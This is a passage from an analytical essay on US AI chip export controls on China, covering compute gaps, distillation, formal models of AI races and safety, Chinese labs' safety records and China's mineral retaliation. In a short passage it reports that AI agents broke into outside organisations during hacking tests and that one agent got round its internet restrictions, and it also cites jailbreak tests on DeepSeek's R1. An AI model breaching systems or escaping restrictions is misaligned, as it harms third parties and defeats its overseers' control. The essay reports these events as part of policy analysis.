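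### From a gap in chips to a gap in time

Because the leader's compute keeps growing, a follower's shortage of compute can be expressed as a delay in years. If the leader has G times as much training compute as the follower, and both grow their compute by a factor of g each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after log G / log g years. With fivefold annual growth, a tenfold gap is a delay of log 10 / log 5, or about 1.4 years, and a sixteenfold gap is a delay of about 1.7 years.

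The Institute for Progress converts the sixteenfold gap into only 13 months. That implies growth of about 13-fold a year instead of fivefold, which is plausible because methods improve along with hardware. Fivefold growth in training compute becomes 13-fold growth in effective compute if better methods make each operation about 2.6 times as productive. The calculation assumes that both sides get the better methods at the same time.

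The formula also applies to the rule on rented chips. With fivefold growth a year, losing a third of the compute suitable for frontier training would set Chinese developers back about three months. ChinaTalk estimates that the United States would gain six months. For that, Chinese developers would have to lose more than half of this compute. This could happen to a small laboratory that rents most of its chips, or to the whole industry if rentals would otherwise have kept growing quickly.

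Actual lags are shorter than the formula predicts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, though it labels the figure speculative. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many. The formula gives a lag of a year and a half, but Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on Epoch's index.

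### Why the models trail by less than the chips

As followers, Chinese developers have the advantage of knowing what works. They can read American research, avoid experiments that failed and buy training data after its price has fallen. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind one another.

The most controversial form of drafting is distillation, in which a developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic accused Alibaba of exchanging more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months, mostly for software engineering and other long tasks. The Chinese government rejects American accusations of malicious distillation. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of the 13-month lag that the compute gap should produce, which is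 equivalent to a fourfold increase in chips (a sixteenfold disadvantage would shrink to fourfold). The evidence for this estimate is thin, since it relies partly on DeepSeek's published experiments.

American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says its defences, which include hiding the model's full reasoning, have cut the data distillers can collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways round them. Users of a coding model still need to see the code it writes and the actions it takes, and a rival can train on those. Resellers in China also offer access to Claude through foreign accounts.

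Even without distillation, matching an existing model takes less compute over time. The essay *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which the research institute MIRI also published, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At those rates, a company with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model in about eight to twelve months without buying more chips. But a commenter objected that the result depends mainly on two or three models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less compute.

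Companies can also gain efficiency through engineering. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examines the code of Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent trained on H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia could then sell to China legally. Tencent split the model into specialised parts so that only some of them worked on each token, used less precise numbers to save memory, and spread the model over many chips. Gupta and his colleagues conclude that limits on hardware are futile. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that a capable company can train a good model on permitted chips. American laboratories can use the same methods on better chips.

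SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* describes a cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance, the others work out how, and the gap closes until the next advance. With each generation, downloadable models have taken half as long to catch up as they did in the one before. If that continues, even a large advantage in chips will give only a brief lead in any one capability, though the leader may be ahead in another by the time the others catch up.

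### The case that the controls helped Huawei

Before October 2022, Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy AI chips from Huawei. Nvidia's were faster, and programmers had spent years writing for CUDA, the software that runs on them. Huawei needed large customers that would put up with faults, report them and pay for the next design, and it gained those customers once the controls took away the better alternative.

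Beijing has added to this demand by telling AI companies to hold off buying H200s. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), it also provides an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups and subsidies for computing power, in addition to the much larger sums for chipmaking. By ChinaTalk's April count, Chinese-made chips already supplied about twice as much computing power as all legal imports. Alibaba expects to train its Qwen models increasingly on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head.

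DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. The move could matter more than any single chip, because customers stay with Nvidia in large part for its software. DeepSeek publishes much of its code, so other Chinese companies could reuse the work.

DeepSeek is also the usual example of scarcity leading to invention. It trained its V3 model in about two months on 2,048 H800s. The often-quoted cost of under $6 million covers only that final run, not the research before it. DeepSeek's engineers rewrote the code that moves data between chips to get round the H800's slow links, which they would have had little reason to do without the controls. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16, which saves money with or without controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes such adaptations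 as a rational market response and argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint.

### The reply

Much of China's effort to build its own chip industry began before the controls, including the Big Fund and Huawei's first Ascend training chip, which came out in 2019. Since 2022, even with money and guaranteed customers, China has not produced an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine or a reliable supply of fast memory. Both require years of experiments and thousands of specialised suppliers, and a larger budget speeds up that work only to a limited extent.

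A shortage of chips also seems unlikely to make laboratories more inventive. A laboratory with more chips can try more ideas, so it should find more good ones, including more efficient methods. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all publicly called access to chips a major constraint.

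RAND describes self-reliance as a trade-off between making progress on models now and becoming more resilient to sanctions later. An engineer who spends a year making Huawei's software work, for example, is not spending that year improving the model. Kyle Chan testified to Congress that Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency and practical uses of AI partly because they lack compute and capital, and partly because Beijing wants them to. If he is right, the controls may have changed what Chinese developers work on as well as how fast they progress.

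Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H200 fits both views. If Washington had never imposed controls, the Chinese government might have seen no need to protect Huawei from a supplier that everyone trusted. But by turning down chips it was allowed to buy, it has shown that it will now accept slower AI development to help its own industry. Loosening the American controls might therefore do little to weaken Huawei.

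### What would have happened otherwise

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed with free access to chips after October 2022. Chinese laboratories would probably have had less compute than American ones anyway, because they have less money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. If a lack of money alone would have left Chinese laboratories with a quarter of the American laboratories' compute, the controls would be responsible for the remaining factor of four in the sixteenfold gap, and for half of the 13 months. If it would have left them with only a tenth, the controls would be responsible for a factor of 1.6 and a little over two months. This division is too simple, because a company that lacks chips also has trouble serving enough customers to earn the money for more.

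The value of a chip licence also depends on which chips it covers. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculate that the change in H200 policy would shrink the gap between Nvidia's fastest chip and the fastest it may sell to China from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. So few H200s have reached China that this effect is also still hypothetical.

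The November rule offers a better test than most because it affects some Chinese laboratories much more than others. If access to compute matters as much as the rule's supporters think, then during 2027 the laboratories that rented most of their chips should fall behind Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which have stockpiles. A wider gap between China and the United States would be weaker evidence, because American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time. Those defences should slow the large Chinese companies too, since Alibaba is accused of distilling on the largest scale. If the gap with the United States does not grow, either companies are evading the rule or compute matters less than the formula implies. Customs records and the number of idle data centres in Southeast Asia would help show which.

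Growth in Chinese chip output is weak evidence that the controls sped up self-reliance, because output was bound to grow quickly from such a small base. Stronger evidence would be a rise in China's share of world output, or faster progress since 2022 in the kinds of equipment that the controls cover than in comparable kinds that they do not. The clearest test would be to let Chinese companies choose freely between Huawei and Nvidia, though Beijing seems unlikely to allow it. If the companies kept buying Huawei's chips, the controls would have helped to create a competitor that can survive without them.

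### Delay now and independence later

The controls could have slowed Chinese AI so far and still leave China stronger in the long run. Suppose that China's computing power would double every year without controls, and that controls halve it at once but prompt extra investment in domestic chips that raises growth to 2.3-fold a year. China would be worse off for about five years and better off after that. If growth rose only to 2.1-fold, China would take 14 years to break even. Nobody can yet measure Chinese growth precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

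Which period matters more depends on when AI becomes decisive, if it ever does. An American official who expects that before 2030 can accept a more independent China in 2035 in exchange for a lead now. One who expects AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, should worry more about losing the Chinese market and the leverage that comes with it.

The delay has been gradual so far. The gap has averaged about seven months and might grow to nine, which is very different from the sudden fall in relative power that makes war attractive in Fearon's and Powell's models, unless a few months turn out to separate an ordinary lead from a decisive strategic advantage. China's dependence on American chips is more worrying. The Institute for Progress expected about 65% of China's computing power in 2027 to come from American-designed chips, and the November rule threatens a large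 share of that. In Copeland's theory, depending on a threatened supply is the most dangerous position, and China could remain in it until its chipmakers solve their problems with memory and lithography.

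## Whether a trailing state takes more risks with AI safety

A lead of seven to nine months over China could make AI safer if American developers use part of it for testing, or more dangerous if Chinese developers skip tests to catch up. Supporters of chip controls tend to stress the first effect and critics the second, but both could occur at once. Formal models of AI races show when each is likely, though actual events fit these models only loosely.

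### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

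Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth almost s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up prefers to let the leader win if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a narrow gap of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, and the chance of disaster is 87.5%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be almost 0.4, compared with 0.1 if the leader won. With a wide gap of 0.6, the leader's safety level rises to 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. Halving the enmity would double the leader's safety level in the narrow race and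 make the wide one completely safe.

The number of teams and what they know also matter. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Chance of disaster if everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

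With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from carelessness. Knowing rivals' progress adds to the danger because a leader cuts its precautions when it sees that a rival is close. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

Secrecy looks less attractive once rivals can respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. Depending on the risk of disaster and what the firms earn in the meantime, they may race, they may hold back together, or either outcome may be possible. Holding back is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities before releasing them. Chip controls that drive Chinese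 computing into hiding could therefore make mutual restraint harder, even if ignorance of a rival's capabilities helps in a race that nobody can slow.

### When a follower gambles and when it gives up

In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a careless team that loses does no harm. This assumption strengthens the case for chip controls. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) drop it in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where either of two states may deploy a technology before understanding its risks. The trailing state takes this gamble if it is both hostile to the leader and fairly capable. Otherwise, it does so only if it catches up.

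A single decision shows why both conditions matter. Stafford and colleagues score winning as 0, losing as −e, where e is enmity, and a disaster as −1. A follower that is sure to lose if it waits could instead deploy an untested system, which wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d and otherwise loses. With these scores, the follower does better by gambling if e is greater than d/(w + d). If the chance of disaster is 15% and the chance of winning is 35%, enmity must exceed 0.3. If the chance of winning is only 5%, enmity must exceed 0.75. With no chance of winning, the follower never gambles as long as it thinks losing is less bad than a disaster.

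A close race can therefore be safer than one with a capable but frustrated follower, because a state that has caught up can compete using technology it understands better. This reverses the 2013 model's conclusion. China's models trail by months, so it is much closer to the capable follower than to the hopeless one. Controls that push it slightly further back could make it more reckless, though it might give up if they left it with no chance.

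Neither model covers a state that thinks losing is worse than a disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. There is little public evidence that Chinese leaders think this way. A trailing state may also have a better option than taking more risks or giving up. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the trailing state renounces one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

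Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether people take more risks when they are behind. Online volunteers played in pairs as companies. Each round, they chose between "Safe" development, which moved them forward one step, and "Unsafe" development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more but raised the winner's risk of losing everything. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third.

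The paper's title overstates its results. Neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance was supported, and they found the effect of falling behind in a later search through the data. It was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the effect was slightly reversed. The opponent's last move was a more reliable predictor, since an Unsafe choice raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by more than 80%. If governments behave the same way, a rival's visible carelessness would be a bigger danger than being behind.

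### What fewer chips do to each side

Developers use compute for safety research as well as for making models more capable, so a shortage has no obvious effect on the balance between them. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models firms that divide their compute between the two. In the model, whether losing compute makes a disaster more likely depends on θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it improves. In the paper's standard example, if a firm loses half its compute and divides the rest as before, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19% when θ is 1.5 and fall by 16% when θ is 0.5. Research on how safety improves with compute is scarce, so nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

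Jensen and colleagues also find that making compute almost free for one competitor brings the risk of disaster close to zero, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured firm can spend its plentiful compute on safety. A modest advantage can increase the risk. Export controls make chips more expensive for the follower rather than cheaper for the leader, so the comparison is loose, but the finding also suggests that a partly effective embargo could be the worst kind.

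How long a leader could halt without losing its lead depends partly on how the follower makes progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that does its own research and also copies the leader. If the leader halts, copying slows as the gap closes, so a follower six months behind takes about 12 months to catch up. If the leader spends those 12 months on safety research, the modeled chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%.

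Chip controls, modelled as slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, would allow a halt of 13.5 months and reduce the risk to 24%. Halving the rate of copying would allow a halt of 15.2 months and reduce the risk to 18%. On these figures, better security and defences against distillation could allow as long a halt as chip controls.

Gan took the main inputs from a scenario and does not offer them as estimates. The most important assumption is that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening against its project. If the follower instead continues until it finishes too, the 12-month halt reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. A lead therefore greatly improves safety only if the leader can eventually stop the follower, and being stopped is what a follower has most reason to fear.

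### Whether the leaders have used their lead

American politicians and companies have often treated the lead over China as a reason to avoid safety rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". He cites OpenAI's warning to the US government in March 2025 about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". He thinks this is a bad trade because leads in AI last only months, while the loss of oversight may be permanent. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judge that an American government drive for unilateral control of AI would carry a high risk of both war and loss of control. They work at MIRI, which favours an international halt.

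In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy close to the 2013 model. It revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, and dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's closest competitors are American, however, so chip controls on China do not widen its lead over OpenAI. In the 2013 model only the gap to the runner-up counts, so if the runner-up is American, even a total embargo on China would not make the leader any safer. China could still matter if its laboratories minded an American victory much more than an American rival would. Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese one is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.9. The leader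 could maintain a safety level of 0.5 against the American rival, but only 0.33 against the Chinese one. Controls that widened the Chinese gap to 0.45 would raise the leader's safety to 0.5, but widening it further would not raise safety any more.

The leading companies did stop some work later in 2026. In July, during a hacking test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where developers share models. OpenAI then suspended part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, said at the end of August that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent got round its internet restrictions. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also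 shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

These pauses are weak evidence that a lead makes companies more cautious. The companies could stop for a few weeks and still keep most of their seven-month lead, but they reportedly stopped because of accidents and failed safeguards, and might have done so even with a Chinese rival close behind. Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, suggests that domestic competition still discouraged them from slowing down. He called for coordination among companies and countries, and for outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match that. Slowing down would depend on coordination, which President Trump showed little interest in leading, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

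### The safety record of Chinese laboratories

China has kept adding AI rules while under chip controls. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment if their services could influence public opinion. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The South China Morning Post reported that further rules, on chatbots that imitate people, took effect in July 2026.

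Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, business misconduct and personal rights. The 2023 rules also exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, although a dangerous system could cause harm while still in the laboratory. China regulates AI more strictly than a reckless trailing state would, but its binding rules largely leave out the dangers described in models of an AI race.

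Chinese companies have made voluntary promises about those dangers. Zhipu signed the international safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set that December. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with limits for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. These promises came while the controls were tightening, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the controls simply made companies desperate, but signing them required little of the companies.

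Safety in practice has fallen short of the promises. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common jailbreak on DeepSeek's R1-0528. The model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. The gap is too large to dismiss just because the center belongs to a government that competes with China.

Some American models did almost as badly in other tests. In tests by Cisco researchers in January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 gave harmful answers to all 50 prompts and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model to 96% of them, although Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety, while xAI and Meta were in the D range along with Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Zhipu scored slightly higher than Alibaba, which has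 much more compute.

All of these assessments are at least about a year old, and they depend heavily on what companies publish. The worst accidents reported in 2026 happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, which run the most capable agents and disclosed what went wrong. A Chinese laboratory might have had a similar accident without disclosing it.

### Open weights and theft

Once a company releases a model's weights, it cannot take them back or stop anyone from removing the safeguards. A trailing company still has good reasons to release them. It cannot charge as much as the leader, so it gives up less income by doing so, and it gains users and outside engineers. A chip shortage adds another reason, because customers can run the model on their own hardware. In February 2025, DeepSeek temporarily stopped accepting new payments for its online service because it was short of servers.

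Open release of model weights is more clearly linked to trailing than to a shortage of chips. Meta released the weights of its Llama models when it was behind OpenAI and had plenty of chips. Alibaba has released many Qwen models openly, but in September 2025 it withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, which suggests that a company becomes less willing to release weights once it has something valuable to sell. China's Five-Year Plan of 2021 already promoted open-source software. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that openness helped to attract talent and complained about the chip ban, but he did not connect the two.

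Chip controls give a trailing state a stronger motive for theft, because a stolen model is already trained. A large training run would take years on the chips that a Chinese company may rent without a licence, while copying the finished weights could take hours. The thief would still need chips to run the model. But Chinese interest in American AI secrets predates the controls. US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying files about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit Chinese firms. They say he began copying in May 2022, five months before the first chip rules.

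Distillation is more closely tied to scarce compute because it replaces some of the training that a follower lacks the chips to do. It can also weaken safety, since a model trained to imitate another's useful answers may not learn its refusals. But a follower with plenty of chips would also be tempted to use distillation, because it saves compute.

### Scarce chips or other causes

No Chinese laboratory is publicly known to have skipped a safety test because it lacked chips. Many of the tests that Chinese models fail need little compute. Asking a model 50 harmful questions takes almost none, and training it to refuse them takes little compared with building it. Weak refusals therefore probably reflect what Chinese regulators and customers ask for, and how much a company cares about safety. A chip shortage would first affect safety work that needs more compute, such as long trials of autonomous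 agents or using one AI system to monitor another, and outsiders can see very little of that work in China.

Time pressure could matter more than compute. A laboratory that expects to lose access to rented chips might rush a training run and cut short the testing that follows. This can be checked because the November 2026 rule hits smaller laboratories hardest. If those laboratories began publishing fewer safety results, or released models sooner after training, while Alibaba and Tencent did not, scarcity would be a likely cause. Zhipu's reported delays suggest that the shortage may so far have slowed its work without making it rush.

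## China's economic retaliation

Beijing's economic retaliation is on the public record, whereas outsiders see little of how a chip shortage affects safety work in Chinese laboratories. Since 2023 China has restricted exports of minerals that Western chipmakers, carmakers and arms manufacturers need, and its regulators have acted against foreign chip companies. Only some of these measures were responses to chip controls. The rest were responses to tariffs and provide little evidence of how China reacts to losing chips.

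### What set off each measure

On 31 March 2023, the day Japan announced limits on exports of chipmaking equipment, China's internet regulator opened a security review of Micron, the American memory maker. In May it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. Micron was a fairly safe target, because Chinese buyers could get memory from South Korean or domestic companies.

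In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published limits on exports of lithography machines, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. It extended the requirement to graphite in October, three days after the United States tightened its chip rules, and to antimony in 2024. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. A week later it opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia.

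In the next round, China responded to President Trump's announcement of tariffs on most of the world by requiring licences for seven rare earths from April 2025 (VOA, 2026).

China's measures of October 2025 are harder to classify. On 29 September, the US Affiliates Rule had extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October, China added five more rare earths to its export control list and claimed authority over some goods made abroad. China's Commerce Ministry complained that Washington had introduced a string of restrictions within 20 days of trade talks in Madrid. According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), the ministry also said it wanted to stop diversion of the materials. The Affiliates Rule affected thousands of companies in many industries, so China was responding to American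 export controls in general more than to the loss of AI chips.

| Date | Chinese measure | What came just before | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to May 2023 | Review and partial ban of Micron | US and Japanese chip controls | Chip controls |
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Dutch limits on lithography machines | Chip controls |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US; Nvidia investigation | US memory and equipment rules | Chip controls |
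| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | Global US tariffs | Tariffs |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths; rules for goods made abroad | Affiliates Rule | Export controls in general |

### How the mineral controls work

Under a licensing system, an exporter tells the ministry who will use the material and for what, and the ministry approves, refuses or delays. Even a delay can stop a factory that keeps only a few weeks' stock.

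The December 2024 notice went further, with two clauses described in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). One bans exports to the American military of all dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. The other generally bans sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and some very hard industrial materials to anyone in the United States, and tightens checks on graphite.

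In October 2025 China announced export controls modeled on American ones. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) identifies Chinese versions of the foreign direct product rule, which the United States uses to control exports of chips made in Taiwan, and of the de minimis rule, which covers foreign goods with a small share of controlled content. The Chinese rule applied to products, including chipmaking equipment, that contained even trace amounts of certain rare earths, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a translation of the notice. In principle, Chinese officials could have delayed the shipment of a Dutch lithography machine to Taiwan.

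These threats are credible because of China's share of production. China makes 99% of the world's primary gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, and mines 36% of its antimony, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It is also the largest producer of germanium. China mines 69% of the world's rare earths and makes 94% of its permanent magnets, according to a BBC report relayed by Antena 3's *China produce 94% din magneții permanenți ai lumii*. It also refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

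The quantities are small but hard to replace. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium refining, and much germanium comes from zinc smelters, so higher prices do not quickly increase supply. Dysprosium and terbium, two of the rare earths on the April 2025 list, keep magnets strong at high temperatures in car motors and missiles.

The measured damage varies widely. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01% of annual output. The European price of antimony had more than tripled in 2024 even before the December ban. After the ban, American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico jumped, although neither country mines much of it, so Chinese antimony was probably reaching the United States through middlemen, much as Nvidia chips reach China.

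The rare earth licences did more harm. China's magnet exports in May 2025 were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to close its Chicago plant for lack of magnets. Later that year, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from the company's Chinese factories, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico.

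Carmakers need a steady supply of magnets, much as Japan's fleet needed a steady supply of oil. China can therefore retaliate against the chip controls by restricting magnet exports, which would hurt carmakers quickly without the use of force.

### The Busan truce

The United States responded to China's October 2025 rules by announcing a 100% tariff and controls on key software, according to Caixin's *Beijing Defends Rare Earth Curbs as U.S. Threatens New Tariffs* (2025). The two governments kept talking and held a working-level meeting on 13 October. Most of the new rules were not due to take effect until November or December, which left time for a deal.

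Trump and Xi Jinping reached an agreement in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 and its general ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US until 27 November 2026. It also agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies. The US cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and postponed the Affiliates Rule, according to Antena 3's *China ridică temporar restricțiile* (2025). The H200 announcement came less than six weeks later, and the agreement may have contributed to it.

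China kept many of its restrictions in place. Exporters still need licences for the seven rare earths it restricted in April 2025, and its ban on sales to the American military never lapsed. AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026) reported that on 6 November 2026 American officials told Vice Premier He Lifeng that Beijing must immediately deliver the rare earths it had promised. On 9 November, one day before the suspension of the October rules was due to expire, China extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

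### After the November 2026 chip rule

The American rule on rented computing power came a week after that extension. When China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, the suspension of the mineral ban was about to expire, and letting it lapse was an obvious option. Instead, on 24 November, the ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. The day before, Nvidia had reinstated Jensen Huang, a prominent critic of the controls, with Trump's help. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research group, told VOA that China had paused restrictions aimed at the US but had not dismantled its export controls.

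Relations have worsened since. On 25 November the US announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, which it said it could double if trade talks collapsed. On 30 November China announced that exports of certain legged robots would need a licence from 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) called this a tit-for-tat response to American limits on foreign robots in July. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) gave the official explanation that such machines can do military reconnaissance and bomb disposal.

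The robot controls are fairly mild. They apply to exports to every country but exempt the hardware of some robots with one or two legs, according to CNA's *China imposes export controls on certain robots, Unitree shares plunge*. They also hurt Chinese companies. Unitree, which earns about 40% of its revenue abroad, lost 8% of its market value in a day. CNA expects restrictions on some AI and biotech exports to follow.

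Chinese rules for foreign companies may matter more. Also on 30 November, three American government bodies warned businesses about six Chinese decrees issued since April. The decrees discourage companies from moving supply chains out of China and let officials seize the Chinese assets of multinationals that obey certain foreign export controls, according to Martin's *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*. A company could therefore face punishment in China for complying with the American chip rules. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the warning on 1 December and listed the November chip rule among its grievances, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026). The ministry did not reimpose the mineral ban.

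By early December Beijing had announced no measure that it explicitly tied to the chip rule. Trump and Xi plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. China's suspensions of its mineral controls expire on 10 and 27 January, and the American grace period for existing rentals ends in mid-February. Beijing will therefore have to decide whether to restore the controls before it knows how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

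### Bargaining or desperation

China has mostly limited its own losses, taken steps it could reverse and accepted a way out when its rival offered one, the opposite of what a desperate government would do. Gallium and germanium earn it little, so it loses little by withholding them. It announced its harshest rules weeks before most of them would take effect and suspended them in return for concessions. Trivium China (2025), a consultancy, concluded in October 2025 that Beijing wanted a complete pause in hostile measures while talks continued. Extending a suspension by two months at a time also lets China maintain the threat while giving up almost nothing.

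Beijing had good reasons to protect the truce. Four days before the chip rule came out, the two governments were preparing to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of imports from each other, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. maintain close communication on tariff cuts, trade, investment* (2026). Natixis economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said Beijing needed to hold off on reimposing its rare earth controls, which would end the truce, according to a syndicated report that NDTV carried.

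Some of the measures may not be retaliation. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, thinks China is systematically identifying technologies in which its companies play a key role and placing export controls on them. If he is right, American actions influence the timing of the controls more than the decision to impose them. A government building a permanent licensing system presumably expects to have valuable exports for years to come, so it is probably not acting out of desperation.

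But China did all this when it had strong leverage and could expect relief. A government in that position would probably bargain no matter what its leaders feared about American AI. Japan also negotiated in 1941, until its leaders stopped believing that talks would restore their oil. Beijing's restraint in November is good evidence of how it acts while a friendly president offers summits and tariff cuts, but much weaker evidence of what it would do without them.

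China's retaliation has mainly won relief from very recent restrictions. In mid-2025, after China agreed to speed up rare earth licences, Washington lifted limits on chip design software and let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a slower chip. It had imposed both restrictions only that spring. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule after about six weeks. The chip controls of 2022 to 2024 have proved much harder to loosen. The H200 licences may be an exception, but their connection with minerals is uncertain. If this pattern holds, Beijing has its best chance of softening the November rule in the next few months. Failure would test its patience more than anything has since 2023.

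### When buyers find other suppliers

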